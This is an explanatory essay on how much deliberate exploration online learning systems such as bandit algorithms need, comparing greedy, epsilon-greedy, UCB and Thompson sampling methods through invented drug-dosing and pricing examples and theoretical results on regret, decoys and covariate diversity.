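# How much deliberate exploration deployed learning systems need, and the risks it carries

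## Learning from one's own actions

Some computer systems keep learning after people have started to use them. A news recommender records which headlines readers open and changes what it shows the next reader. A health app records which reminders get people walking and changes what it sends. Such a system produces its own data, because it learns how well an action works only by taking it. It may therefore have to try an option that looks poor so far to find out whether the evidence was misleading. Researchers call this exploration, and they call acting on what already looks best exploitation. The harm from a bad guess ranges from a missed click on a headline to damage to someone's health from a medical treatment, which is a large part of why people disagree about how much a working system should explore.

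*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) traces the problem to William Thompson, who wrote about it in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and credits its modern form to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who set it out in 1952. It is usually called the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has the same difficulty as the doctor.

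### The set-up, with a dosing system as the example

Imagine a hospital system that chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug for each new patient. The right dose differs from person to person, as it does for the blood thinner warfarin. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) attributes warfarin's differences to clinical, demographic and genetic factors. When a patient arrives, the system receives a record, called the context, with details such as age, weight, other illnesses and perhaps a genetic test. The system then picks one of the three doses, which is called the action, or "arm", a term taken from slot machines. Later it receives a number called the reward, such as 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. Then the next patient arrives. A repeated choice of this form is a contextual bandit. Without the records, a single dose has to serve everyone,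 and the problem is a plain multi-armed bandit.

The system sees only the outcome of the dose it gave. If a patient on the medium dose does badly, the data don't show whether the high dose would have done better. Foster and Rakhlin treat this partial feedback as what separates bandit problems from ordinary machine learning, where the learner starts from a finished set of examples with the answers attached. The difficulty comes from the missing outcomes, not from learning case by case. If every report also showed what the other two doses would have done, the system could give the dose with the best results so far and lose little.

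Two patients rarely have identical records, so a separate tally for each kind of patient would take too long to fill. The system instead fits a model that predicts the reward from the record and the dose together, so results from one patient inform the choice for similar ones. To simplify the problem, the theory usually assumes that some setting of this model is correct. It also assumes that today's dose doesn't affect which patients arrive tomorrow. Problems in which actions do change the later situation, as when a robot's step determines where it stands next, belong to reinforcement learning more broadly and are harder.

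To score a learner, theorists compare it with an imaginary doctor who knows in advance the average effect of every dose on every kind of patient. Write *f*(*x*, *a*) for the average reward of dose *a* in patients with record *x*. The regret after *T* patients is the sum, over all of them, of the gap between the best dose and the dose given:

Regret(*T*) = Σ [ *f*(*x*ₜ, best dose for *x*ₜ) − *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ], for *t* = 1 to *T*

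If the best dose for a patient works 80 per cent of the time and the system gives one that works 70 per cent of the time, that patient adds 0.1 to the regret. Over ten such patients, the system loses one good outcome on average.

Theorists mostly ask how regret grows. Suppose a system keeps giving one patient in five a dose that is worse by 0.1. Its regret rises by an average of 0.02 per patient, reaching 20 after a thousand patients and 200 after ten thousand. This is linear regret, and the average loss per patient never shrinks to zero. Regret is sublinear when the average loss shrinks towards zero, even though the total may keep rising. No algorithm can guarantee zero regret, because Foster and Rakhlin show that for the plain bandit with *A* actions and *T* rounds, every algorithm has regret of the order of √(*AT*) on some problem. Sublinear regret is a long-run guarantee, so it offers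 little reassurance to a clinic that will see only three hundred patients.

### The greedy algorithm and three ways to explore

The simplest learner, the greedy algorithm, always gives the dose that looks best on its current estimates and never chooses one in order to learn. It starts by fitting a model to some initial data. For each patient, it predicts the reward of every dose and gives the dose with the highest prediction. It then adds the result to its data and refits the model to all of it.

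Practitioners have reasons to prefer a purely greedy system, which never explores deliberately. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that exploration burdens the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones, which may be unfair, and that it takes engineering work and institutional support that a greedy system doesn't need. Sometimes exploration isn't possible. An online shop, for example, cannot force its customers to buy and review an untested product. But a greedy learner may settle permanently on a worse action because it has stopped collecting the data that would correct its mistake.

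A system explores explicitly when a rule designed to gain information makes it choose an action that does not currently look best. Three such rules are common.

Epsilon-greedy usually gives the dose that looks best so far but, with a small probability ε, picks a dose at random. With ε at 0.1 and three doses, one patient in ten gets a random dose. A third of those patients still get the dose that looks best, so about one patient in fifteen gets a dose that looks inferior. *Selectively Contextual Bandits* (2022) attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and generally good performance. The rule's drawback is that its random picks include every dose equally often, even one that has already failed in hundreds of patients.

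Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods grew out of work by Tze Leung Lai and Robbins in the 1980s. The algorithm computes a range in which the true effect of each dose very probably lies, and picks the dose whose range has the highest upper end. The width of the range shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients who have received the dose. Say the medium dose has an estimated success rate of 70 per cent, give or take 5, after 400 patients, while the high dose stands at 60 per cent, give or take 20, after 25 patients. The upper ends are 75 and 80, so the next patient gets the high dose. If the high dose really is worse, a few more results bring its upper end below 75 and the algorithm stops choosing it, at least until the medium dose's range has narrowed a good deal further.

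Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over how well each dose might work and gives each dose with the probability that it is the best one. To do this, a program draws one plausible set of effects at random from the distribution and gives whichever dose would be best if that draw were true. If the evidence leaves a 15 per cent chance that the high dose is best for a particular patient, that patient has a 15 per cent chance of getting it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that exploration follows automatically, because the draws vary widely while the data are thin and the system therefore tries many actions. As results accumulate, the draws converge and exploration fades.

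The rules differ in how quickly the average loss falls. For the plain bandit, Foster and Rakhlin prove that regret grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy, with ε tuned to the number of patients, and about √*T* for UCB, ignoring logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling also achieves √*T* on average if its starting distribution is correct. If these were the actual growth rates and a hospital treated a hundred times as many patients, linear regret would grow a hundredfold, compared with about 22-fold for epsilon-greedy and tenfold for UCB. These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods can rank differently in practice. For example, *Selectively Contextual Bandits* reports that Thompson sampling tends to do much better than UCB in use.

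A system can also learn a good deal without deliberate exploration. Suppose the greedy algorithm gives frail patients the low dose and robust patients the medium dose, because those look best for them. It then collects results on both doses, and if the patients within each group differ enough, those results may be all it needs to correct its mistakes about either dose. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call this natural exploration, as opposed to forced exploration. The result of one action can also change beliefs about others, and Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, deal largely with problems of this kind. For example, if the benefit of a drug rises in a straight line with the dose, results at the low and medium doses help predict the benefit of the high one.

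A nurse reading the chart couldn't tell a forced trial from an ordinary greedy choice, because in both cases the patient gets a dose and a result comes back. They differ in whether that dose looked best for that patient at the time. But a dose can look best on very poor evidence, and then the outcome of the greedy choice is as uncertain as that of a random one.

### Exploratory actions, harmful trials and lasting harm

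For this reason the number of exploratory actions is a bad stand-in for the amount of harm, and three quantities need separate tallies. Deliberately exploratory actions are the occasions on which a system takes an action that does not look best, under a rule for gaining information. A harmful trial action is one taken before its effects are known that leaves someone worse off than a known alternative would have, whether or not anybody meant it as an experiment. Lasting harm is the loss to everyone who keeps getting the worse action because the system never learns that another is better. (Nobody can see what another dose would have done for a particular patient, so "worse off" has to mean a worse chance of a good outcome.)

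An invented example shows how the tallies can differ. The hospital treats 10,000 patients and has only two doses to choose from. One in five patients carries a certain gene variant, which the record shows. Doctors know from years of use that the standard dose works for 50 per cent of carriers and 75 per cent of everyone else. Nobody has good data on a new, higher dose, which in fact works for 90 per cent of carriers and 60 per cent of the rest. The best policy is therefore to give the higher dose to the 2,000 carriers and the standard dose to everyone else.

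In the first example, an exploring system has records of a few early cases in which the higher dose happened to go badly. The dose looks worse for everyone, but a built-in rule still gives it to the first 200 patients. About 40 of them are carriers and benefit. The other 160 have a lower chance of a good outcome than they would on the standard dose, which results in 24 fewer good outcomes among them. If these results are enough to correct the estimates, every later patient gets the right dose.

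A greedy system with the same unlucky file never gives the higher dose, so it harms nobody by experimenting. But it also leaves 2,000 carriers on a dose that works half the time when another would work nine times in ten, which means 800 fewer good outcomes.

Suppose the greedy system instead starts with 800 old records of non-carriers on the higher dose, from a clinic whose patients were healthier, and 90 per cent of them did well. Carriers in the same file also did well, so the higher dose looks best for everybody and everybody gets it. Only 60 per cent of new non-carriers do well on it, but it takes about 800 of their results to bring the combined average down to the standard dose's 75 per cent. The system then returns non-carriers to the standard dose. It has still taken no exploratory actions, since each patient received the dose that looked best at the time.

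| | Exploring system | Greedy, unlucky file | Greedy, over-optimistic file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately exploratory actions | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful trial actions | about 160 | 0 | about 800 |
| Good outcomes lost by never learning | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Regret (all good outcomes lost) | 24 | 800 | 120 |

Switching from the exploring system to a greedy one removes all 200 exploratory actions in both cases. This replaces harmful trials with lasting harm when the file is unlucky, and increases harmful trials fivefold when it is over-optimistic. More exploration isn't necessarily safer either. If the rule had covered the first 2,000 patients instead of 200, it would have given 1,600 people a worse chance and taught the system little that it needed.

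Regret combines all of this into a single sum, and by that measure the exploring system does much better. But the sum doesn't show that all 24 lost outcomes fall among the first 200 patients, while later patients benefit. Regret also measures against perfect knowledge, and a hospital might care more about the comparison with what it did before. Compared with giving everyone the standard dose, the 200 trials led to a net loss of 8 good outcomes, because the 40 carriers among them gained 16.

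### Where the positions divide

Most bandit theorists hold that deliberate trials are usually unavoidable, because a system that never tries options that look worse often cannot discover that it misjudged them. Others answer that variety can serve the same purpose. Bastani and colleagues argue that this variety can come from the people a system serves. It can also come from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Researchers who study safe exploration accept trials but keep them within a stated limit on harm, often measured against a baseline policy, an existing way of acting whose performance is known to be acceptable. Where no later good performance could make up for a mistake, some researchers would have the system ask for help or abstain.

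Part of the disagreement is about which tally matters most. Bastani and colleagues observe that giving a particular patient anything but the treatment estimated to be best may be unethical. On that view, the 200 exploratory actions in the table are wrong in themselves, whatever harm they prevent later. The rest of the disagreement is about facts. It is uncertain whether the people a real system serves differ enough for a greedy learner to correct itself, and whether the system could tell if they did not. It is also uncertain whether cutting exploration reduces harmful actions among real patients and users, and the invented hospital shows that it might not. Foster and Rakhlin consider the theory essentially complete for problems with one decision per round, and its algorithms are widely deployed. For problems that unfold over many steps, they write that it remains unclear how much deliberate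 exploration matters in practice, and in which domains.

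## The case that deliberate exploration is needed

Suppose a system can take two actions, one of which succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and it knows neither figure. It tries each action once and then follows the greedy algorithm, always taking the action with the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better action fails on its one trial and the worse one succeeds. The better action then has a success rate of zero, while the worse action's rate can fall but never reach zero, because it has succeeded once. The system therefore takes the worse action in every later round.

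Each of those rounds yields 0.2 fewer successes on average, so the expected loss is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 successes per round, or 300 in 10,000 rounds. A run with the bad start loses about 2,000 successes, while most other runs lose few or none. The 300 is a minimum because the system can get stuck in other ways. If both first trials fail and the system breaks ties at random, the worse action has a 42 per cent chance of succeeding first, and the better one then stays at zero, as before. This adds about 6 percentage points to the 15 per cent chance of getting stuck.

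An engineer could not detect the problem from the later data, because the system predicts that its chosen action will succeed about half the time, and it does. More data of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain. But if the system picked an action at random once in every hundred rounds, it would try the better action about 50 times in 10,000 rounds, and a few successes would be enough to make it switch back.

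### The least exploration that will do

Exploration costs something as well, and Lai and Robbins worked out a minimum in 1985. Their bound covers every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, whatever the true success rates are. In the long run, such a learner must take each inferior action at least about this many times in *T* rounds:

ln *T* / KL(inferior, best)

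KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from one distribution rule out another. For success rates *p* and *q* it equals *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). For 50 per cent against 70 per cent that comes to 0.087, so 10,000 rounds call for about 106 trials of the worse action, at a cost of 21 successes. Running ten times as long adds only another 26 trials or so. (The formula is exact only in the limit, so these figures are a guide.)

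The logarithm comes from the need to keep regret low even in a rival world where the 50 per cent action succeeds slightly more than 70 per cent of the time. If a learner tries this action *n* times and gets typical results, those results would be about e^(−*n*·KL) times as likely in the rival world. A learner that stopped trying the action there would miss the best option for nearly all *T* rounds, so to keep its regret low it can let this happen with a probability of only about 1/*T*. This requires *n*·KL to reach about ln *T*, so the number of trials must keep growing as *T* grows.

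The greedy algorithm can make fewer trials than the bound requires only because its regret in this problem is linear, so the bound doesn't cover it. It avoids losing about 21 successes to harmful trials but loses at least 300 to lasting harm. The bound applies only to how often a learner takes an inferior action, so it doesn't establish whether those trials have to be deliberate.

### Decoys

In the opening example, the system learns nothing about one action from trying the other, but real systems often know something about how their actions are related. If the system knew that the two success rates add up to 120 per cent, then after seeing one action succeed 50 per cent of the time over enough rounds, it would infer that the other succeeds 70 per cent of the time and switch.

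Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly which kinds of knowledge have this effect. They give the learner a list of candidate reward functions, including the true one, that each assign an average reward to every action. In each round, the greedy algorithm finds the candidate with the best least-squares fit to the data and takes the action with the highest average reward under that candidate.

One of their examples has two actions and two candidates. The actions pay either 2 and 1 on average, or 0.5 and 1. Suppose the truth is 2 and 1, but an unlucky first result on the first action makes 0.5 and 1 fit better. The algorithm then keeps taking the second action and receives about 1, which both candidates predict, so the results never reveal the mistake. Now suppose the truth is 0.5 and 1, and a lucky first result points to 2 and 1. The algorithm takes the first action, receives about 0.5 rather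 than the predicted 2, and corrects itself. A greedy learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them, but it can fail to correct an underestimate because it avoids that action.

Slivkins and colleagues call the false candidate in the unlucky case a decoy. A decoy is a reward function that gives a suboptimal action its true average reward but wrongly ranks that action as the best. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every suboptimal action, knowing its exact average reward would be enough to prove it suboptimal. This is true exactly when the list contains no decoy for the true reward function.

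Their main theorem for problems without contexts has two parts. In it, *K* is the number of actions and Γ is the function gap, the smallest non-zero difference between a given function and any other candidate on any action.

- If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's expected regret after *t* rounds is at most the length of the starting phase plus a constant times (*K*/Γ)² log *t*, with Γ measured from the true function. This holds for any starting data.
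- If the truth has a decoy and the algorithm starts with one result per action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best action in every later round. That probability is at least e^(−*cK*/Γ²) for some constant *c*, with Γ measured from the decoy. Expected regret is then linear.

The proof of the logarithmic bound shows that the algorithm stops taking a suboptimal action once it has tried it on the order of *K* log *t*/Γ² times. By then, the action's average reward is within Γ/2 of its true value. Any candidate with a different value for this action is off by at least Γ/2 across all those tries, so its total squared error is larger than the truth's. The best-fitting candidate must therefore have the right value for this action. By self-identifiability, the action is suboptimal according to that candidate too, so the algorithm stops taking it.

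Permanent lock-in requires two chance events. The single starting result on each of the other actions must be close to the decoy's prediction, and the running average on the decoy's best action must always stay close to its true value. These events involve different actions, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. When both occur, the decoy fits best at the start, and every later result is consistent with it.

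### Which problems have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues then looked for decoys in the most-studied reward structures, after rounding the values to keep the lists finite. In problems without contexts, they found decoys almost everywhere.

Dose-finding illustrates the quadratic case. Suppose the benefit of a drug follows a hump-shaped curve of known curvature, 0.8 − (dose − 0.6)², on a scale where doses run from 0 to 1. The best dose is 0.6, and a dose of 0.5 gives a benefit of 0.79. A curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.5 with a height of 0.79 is a decoy. A system that has settled on this curve gives a dose of 0.5 and observes an average benefit of 0.79, as the curve predicts, so nothing it observes leads it to change the dose. Each patient gets only 0.01 less benefit than at the best dose. But a curve that peaks at a dose of 0.2 with a height of 0.64 is also a decoy, and settling on it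 reduces the benefit by 0.16 per patient.

Decoys exist for almost all instances of higher-degree polynomials and of Lipschitz problems, in which the learner knows only a limit on how fast rewards can change between similar actions. In a Lipschitz problem, almost any suboptimal action can be the decoy's best action. The decoy gives that action its true reward, and rewards for other actions fall in every direction from there as steeply as the limit allows.

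A greedy learner can get stuck in linear problems too, even though a few well-chosen actions would reveal all the coefficients. If it keeps repeating one action, it learns only that action's average reward. In the linear problems that Slivkins and colleagues analyse, the best action sets each feature to plus or minus one, matching the sign of its coefficient. The decoy is a false set of coefficients with the wrong sign for the least important feature. Its other coefficients are adjusted so that it still predicts the correct reward for the action that looks best under it.

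Changing contexts matter because a greedy system takes different actions in different contexts. A decoy then has to agree with the truth about the chosen action in every context, which is much harder. If rewards are linear and the contexts vary in enough directions (covariate diversity is one such condition), no decoy exists, because the results determine all the coefficients whatever policy the system follows. Linear problems with less varied contexts can still have decoys. In one such case, the reward of one action depends on a coefficient that no other action shares, so a system that has wrongly rejected this action learns nothing about that coefficient from the other actions.

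Diverse contexts alone are not enough either. Almost all instances of Lipschitz contextual problems have decoys, so a greedy hospital system that assumed only that similar patients respond similarly to similar doses would have little protection, however varied its patients were. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that a greedy learner seems to need both diverse contexts and a model with a fixed set of parameters to succeed. Such a model lets the learner draw conclusions about actions far from those it has tried.

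### A seller who stops learning

A company could fall into the trap by following normal pricing practice. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who quotes a price to one customer after another, as a lender does with car loans. Under what they call the myopic Bayesian policy, the seller updates its beliefs about demand after each customer and then charges whatever price maximises expected profit on the next sale. Variants of this policy are common in practice.

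In Harrison and colleagues' simplest example, the seller knows that one of two demand curves is right. On the steep curve, the chance of a sale at price *p* is 1.4 − 0.9*p*, and the best price is 0.78. On the shallow curve, the chance is 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the best price is 1.33. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of all customers buy in either case. The researchers call this price uninformative because the seller can't learn which curve is right from a sale or a refusal.

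When the seller puts a probability of two-thirds on the shallow curve, the price it expects to be most profitable is exactly 1. It learns nothing from charging that price, so it charges 1 again. A seller that starts with a different belief can also end up in this position. As its price gets closer to 1, each customer shifts its belief less, and Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand curves the belief can approach two-thirds but never cross it.

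A seller who starts out undecided between the curves has a three-in-four chance of getting stuck. The seller's probability for the shallow curve starts at one-half and can end only at zero, when the seller correctly settles on the steep curve, or at two-thirds, when the seller gets stuck. A Bayesian's final belief, averaged over all the ways the sales might go, must equal the starting one, so the chance of ending at two-thirds is 1/2 ÷ 2/3, or 3/4. If the shallow curve is the true one, the seller gets stuck every time.

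A stuck seller permanently loses 6 or 8 per cent of the best possible profit, depending on which demand curve is right. In simulations, the average loss after 500 customers was about 27 customers' worth of ideal profit and still growing linearly. Deliberate experiments removed nearly all of this loss. One version of the policy charged a price of 0.5 whenever the seller's belief came within 0.3 of two-thirds, and lost only about four customers' worth of profit over 2,000 customers.

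The example is artificial, since no real seller can narrow demand down to two curves and know where they cross. Some pairs of curves also don't create a trap. With two S-shaped (logit) curves, Harrison and colleagues found that the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, and the seller learns the truth quickly. But most of the other demand models they tried did create the trap. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) shows the same problem in electricity pricing, with a numerical example in which a utility that treats its current demand estimates as correct settles on wrong ones.

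Sometimes the uninformative price is also the best one. To confirm that it is the best, the seller then has to charge other prices and give up revenue. *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) uses this conflict to show that every pricing policy has worst-case regret at least on the order of √*T*.

### How likely the trap is

Someone who favours greedy systems could accept all these proofs and still doubt that lock-in happens often enough to matter. Slivkins and colleagues concede that the failure probability could be quite low. With ten actions and a function gap of 0.1, the exponent in their bound is some multiple of 1,000. If the multiple were one, the guaranteed probability of failure would have more than 400 zeros after the decimal point.

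That figure is only a lower bound, and the true probability can be much higher: it is 15 per cent in the opening example and three in four for the undecided seller. But the opening example allows only one starting result per action, and a real system would usually have more. With ten results for each action, the chance that the 70 per cent action fails every time is about six in a million.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this calculation greatly understates the risk. The greedy algorithm can abandon the better action if that action looks somewhat worse than its rival at the start and the rival's average then stays high enough, even if the better action doesn't fail every time. For two unrelated actions with *N* starting results each, the paper proves that the probability of the algorithm never taking the better action again is at least on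 the order of 1/√*N*, if their success rates differ by less than about 1/√*N*. A hundred times as much starting data therefore reduces this lower bound on the risk only tenfold.

When the gap is large relative to the amount of data, their bound falls exponentially, because the starting data usually identify the better action. The slow decline applies when the actions are nearly equal, so each wrong choice loses little. With 100 results per action and a gap of 0.1, the expected loss is on the order of 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors. A small clinic might never notice that loss, but it would add up to a great deal on a platform with millions of users.

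Being slightly less greedy doesn't remove the problem. Banihashem and colleagues let each decision-maker replace an action's average with any value inside a confidence range, whether optimistic, pessimistic or random. If the width of the range for a given amount of data doesn't grow with the number of rounds, permanent failure still has a positive probability and regret still grows linearly. UCB avoids this because its range for the same amount of data widens slowly as the rounds go by. A small fraction of the decision-makers can do the exploring for everyone. If they are consistently optimistic, their trials inform the rest, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with their degree of optimism.

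Users' own experimentation may not supply enough exploration. A person who uses an AI tool several times in a row has a reason to experiment early and benefit later. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models this with a stream of self-interested users, each of whom makes a fixed number of choices between two options after seeing everyone's earlier results. These users do explore, but expected regret still grows linearly, whatever that fixed number is. The model includes a small penalty for each attempt, so users eventually stop trying an option that looks poor enough, even if many later users would gain from another trial.

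The best reply on behalf of greedy methods concerns how long a system will run. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, point out that clinical trials and product launches end, so a small enough chance of permanent failure may cost less than the exploration needed to remove it. Their algorithm takes the action with the highest value of

(successes + α) / (trials + β)

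where α and β stand for successes and trials that never took place. Take α = 4 and β = 0 in the opening example. After the bad start, the better action scores 4 and the worse one 5. The system takes the worse action once more, its score drops to 3 at most, and the system goes back to the better one.

Zhou and colleagues split the regret into a part from lock-in, which grows with the number of rounds, and a transient part from trying inferior actions before dropping them. Raising α makes lock-in exponentially rarer but increases the transient part. For success rates of 70 and 50 per cent, 10,000 rounds and β at zero, the best α is about 4 by their approximate formulas. The chance of lock-in is then about one in 4,000, and the expected loss is about 5 successes, compared with at least 300 for the plain greedy algorithm. Calculating this α requires the true success rates and the number of rounds,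 but they also developed versions that need neither. In their simulations, the tuned algorithms matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods.

A loss of 5 is also well below the 21 from the Lai–Robbins formula. The two figures are consistent because the Lai–Robbins bound describes the long run and excludes learners whose regret grows linearly. This algorithm's regret does grow linearly, but very slowly. On the same approximations, its loss would overtake the Lai–Robbins figure after roughly half a million rounds.

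This hardly counts as a success for the greedy algorithm, though. After the bad start, the better action has the worse record, and the system returns to it only because the designers credited it with four successes that never happened. They did this to stop the system from giving up on an action too early, so the rule is a form of explicit exploration. The result does undermine the idea that a system with a limited life has to keep exploring throughout it.

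### When the greedy algorithm succeeds

In some problems the greedy algorithm needs no deliberate exploration. A shop deciding how much stock to order can work out afterwards what any other order would have earned, provided it observes demand even when it sells out. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that learners can have sublinear regret without any exploration when all the uncertainty comes from outside events, such as demand or prices, that they observe and cannot influence. In their simulations of energy storage, a purely greedy method also lost less than one that explored. But if the learner doesn't know how its actions are rewarded or how they change the situation, every purely greedy method has linear regret on some problem.

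Slivkins and colleagues argue that the greedy algorithm succeeds only in problems where almost any sensible method would. They define a class of algorithms that only have to avoid an action once the data have established its average reward with high confidence and shown it to be suboptimal. Such an algorithm may explore wastefully, and may even keep taking a poor action as long as the list of candidates allows that action to be the best. Yet in a self-identifiable problem, every algorithm in this class has sublinear regret, just as the greedy algorithm does.

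But two algorithms can both have sublinear regret while one gives many more patients the worse treatment. In an easy problem, a hospital might still have good reason to prefer the greedy algorithm.

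## The case that varied contexts can replace exploration

In natural exploration, a greedy system learns from the differences between people. This can replace deliberate trials if people's records vary so much that, whatever the system currently believes, each action looks best for some of the people who arrive.

Statisticians first proved results of this kind for very simple problems. Bastani and colleagues cite Michael Woodroofe's 1979 work on a problem with one uncertain action and one covariate, a number the learner sees before it acts. In 2013, Alexander Goldenshluger and Assaf Zeevi wrote that they had been unable to prove the greedy algorithm optimal for problems with linear rewards. Bastani and colleagues showed that with two actions, the greedy algorithm's regret grows at the slowest possible rate if the contexts meet a condition they call covariate diversity.

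### What covariate diversity requires

In a hospital with two treatments, for example, each patient's record is a list of *d* numbers, *X*. Each treatment *i* has its own unknown list of weights, βᵢ. Its average reward for a patient is X·βᵢ, the sum of each number in the record multiplied by its weight. The system estimates a treatment's weights by least squares from the patients who received it.

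Let *u* be the estimated weights of treatment 1 minus those of treatment 2. Treatment 1 looks better for patients with *X*·*u* > 0, and treatment 2 looks better for patients with *X*·*u* < 0. If each patient is a point in space, these two groups lie on opposite sides of a flat surface through the origin, the point where every number in the record is zero. The surface turns as the estimates change. Covariate diversity has to hold for every position of the surface:

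λ_min( E[ *X* *X*ᵀ · 1{*X*·*u* ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ for every vector *u*, where λ₀ > 0

E stands for the average over patients, and 1{…} equals one for patients on the chosen side and zero for everyone else. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the smallest average of (*X*·*v*)² · 1{*X*·*u* ≥ 0} over all patients for any direction *v* of length 1. It measures the spread of patients on the chosen side in the direction where they spread least. The condition requires the patients on each side of any flat surface through the origin to spread out from the origin in every direction.

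In the smallest example, each patient's record is a single number, +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half. The chosen side consists of the +1 patients if *u* is positive and the −1 patients if *u* is negative. Either way, it contains half of all patients, each with *X*² = 1, so the average is 1/2. If *u* is zero, all patients are included and the average is 1. The condition therefore holds with λ₀ = 1/2.

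Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for treatment A and 0.2 for treatment B, but the early estimates are 0.1 and 0.3. The system gives B to the +1 patients and A to the −1 patients. Both choices are wrong, and each patient loses 0.4 on average. A negative reward means a result below some fixed standard. The −1 patients on A average −0.6, which raises the estimate of A's weight towards 0.6, while the results of the +1 patients on B lower B's estimate towards 0.2. If each early estimate came from ten results, five more typical results on each treatment make the two estimates equal, and soon afterwards the system switches both groups to the right treatment. It has taken no exploratory actions, though about ten patients received the worse treatment.

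### Why regret then grows only logarithmically

The proof for two treatments starts by showing that neither can drop out of use. Let *x*_max be the greatest possible length of a patient's record, treated as a vector. The patients on one side of the surface contribute at least λ₀ to the average spread in any direction, and no patient can contribute more than *x*_max², so the patients on that side must make up at least λ₀/*x*_max² of all patients. The same argument with −*u* covers the other side. In the example with +1 and −1, this minimum share is one half.

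Each treatment needs varied patients as well as a steady supply of them, because a thousand results from identical patients reveal only one combination of the weights. Bastani and colleagues therefore use the condition again. On average, each new patient adds at least λ₀/2 to the smallest eigenvalue of a treatment's data matrix, the sum of *X* *X*ᵀ over everyone who received that treatment. The factor of one half allows for ties. After *t* patients the eigenvalue is at least λ₀*t*/4, except with a probability of at most *d* · e^(−*C*₁*t*), where *C*₁ = λ₀/(40*x*_max²). So each treatment's data spread out in every direction, and the spread grows at least in proportion to time.

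Least squares should recover the weights from data like these, but the patients on each treatment aren't an ordinary random sample, because the system's earlier results influenced who got which treatment. The proof relies instead on the noise in each new reward, which averages zero whatever happened before. A concentration inequality for sequences with this property shows that the error in the estimated weights shrinks like 1/√*t*.

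An error of that size can make the system choose the worse treatment only for patients whose two treatments differ in average reward by less than about 1/√*t*, and such a patient loses no more than that. Bastani and colleagues also assume a margin condition, which says that the share of patients whose treatments differ by a non-zero amount of at most κ is no more than *C*₀κ, for some constant *C*₀. Only about 1/√*t* of patients can then get the worse treatment, so the average loss at time *t* is about 1/√*t* × 1/√*t* = 1/*t*. The total loss through time *T* is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*, or roughly ln *T*. Without the margin condition, the average loss could be as large as 1/√*t*, and the total would grow like √*T*.

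Goldenshluger and Zeevi had already shown that no algorithm can beat logarithmic growth in problems of this kind, so the greedy algorithm has the best possible rate. But the constant in front of the logarithm grows at least in proportion to *d*/λ₀², and λ₀ has to shrink as records get more detailed. If no record vector is longer than 1, the spread over all *d* directions adds up to at most 1, and at most half of that can be guaranteed on each side of the surface, so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/(2*d*). With ten numbers per record and noise typical of success-or-failure outcomes, the bound is nearly 6 million times ln *T* even with favourable values for everything else, so it guarantees nothing until the hospital has treated about 100 million patients. Proofs like this one use generous constants, and the greedy algorithm does far better in simulations, but the theorem gives a real clinic no useful limit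 on its losses.

Varied contexts also help systems that explore. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025) lists two results in which the regret of LinUCB, the UCB method for linear rewards, stops growing under similar diversity conditions. A comparison between a greedy system with varied patients and an exploring system with uniform ones would therefore be biased toward the greedy one.

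### A constant term breaks the condition

In the example with +1 and −1, each treatment's effect on one group is exactly the opposite of its effect on the other, so results from either group are enough to determine its effect on both. A more realistic model adds a constant to the reward, making it *a* + *bx* instead of *bx*, so that a treatment can work well or badly for everyone. The context then becomes (1, *x*), where the 1 is the same for every patient.

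Covariate diversity now fails. For *u* = (−1, 0), the product *X*·*u* is −1 for every patient, so nobody is on the chosen side and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. This *u* describes a system that estimates treatment 1 to be worse than treatment 2 by the same amount for everyone. Such a system never gives treatment 1 again, so it collects no new data on treatment 1 that could correct a wrong estimate.

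The condition can fail even when both treatments stay in use. For *u* = (0, 1), the +1 patients get treatment 1 and the −1 patients get treatment 2. Everyone on treatment 1 has the context (1, 1), so the system can estimate *a* + *b* from their results, but not *a* or *b* separately. It therefore can't work out how treatment 1 would do for the −1 patients, whose average result on it would be *a* − *b*.

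Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their condition excludes constant terms, which are standard in applied statistics. The contexts that satisfy it are roughly symmetric around the origin, so for a good range of records the exact opposite record is also reasonably common. Their examples include uniform distributions over a region around the origin, bell-shaped distributions centred on it and cut off at some distance, and independent coin flips. Under this condition, each of two different treatments must be better for a fixed share of patients. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a new drug that is better for everyone, the case in which permanently rejecting the drug would do the most harm.

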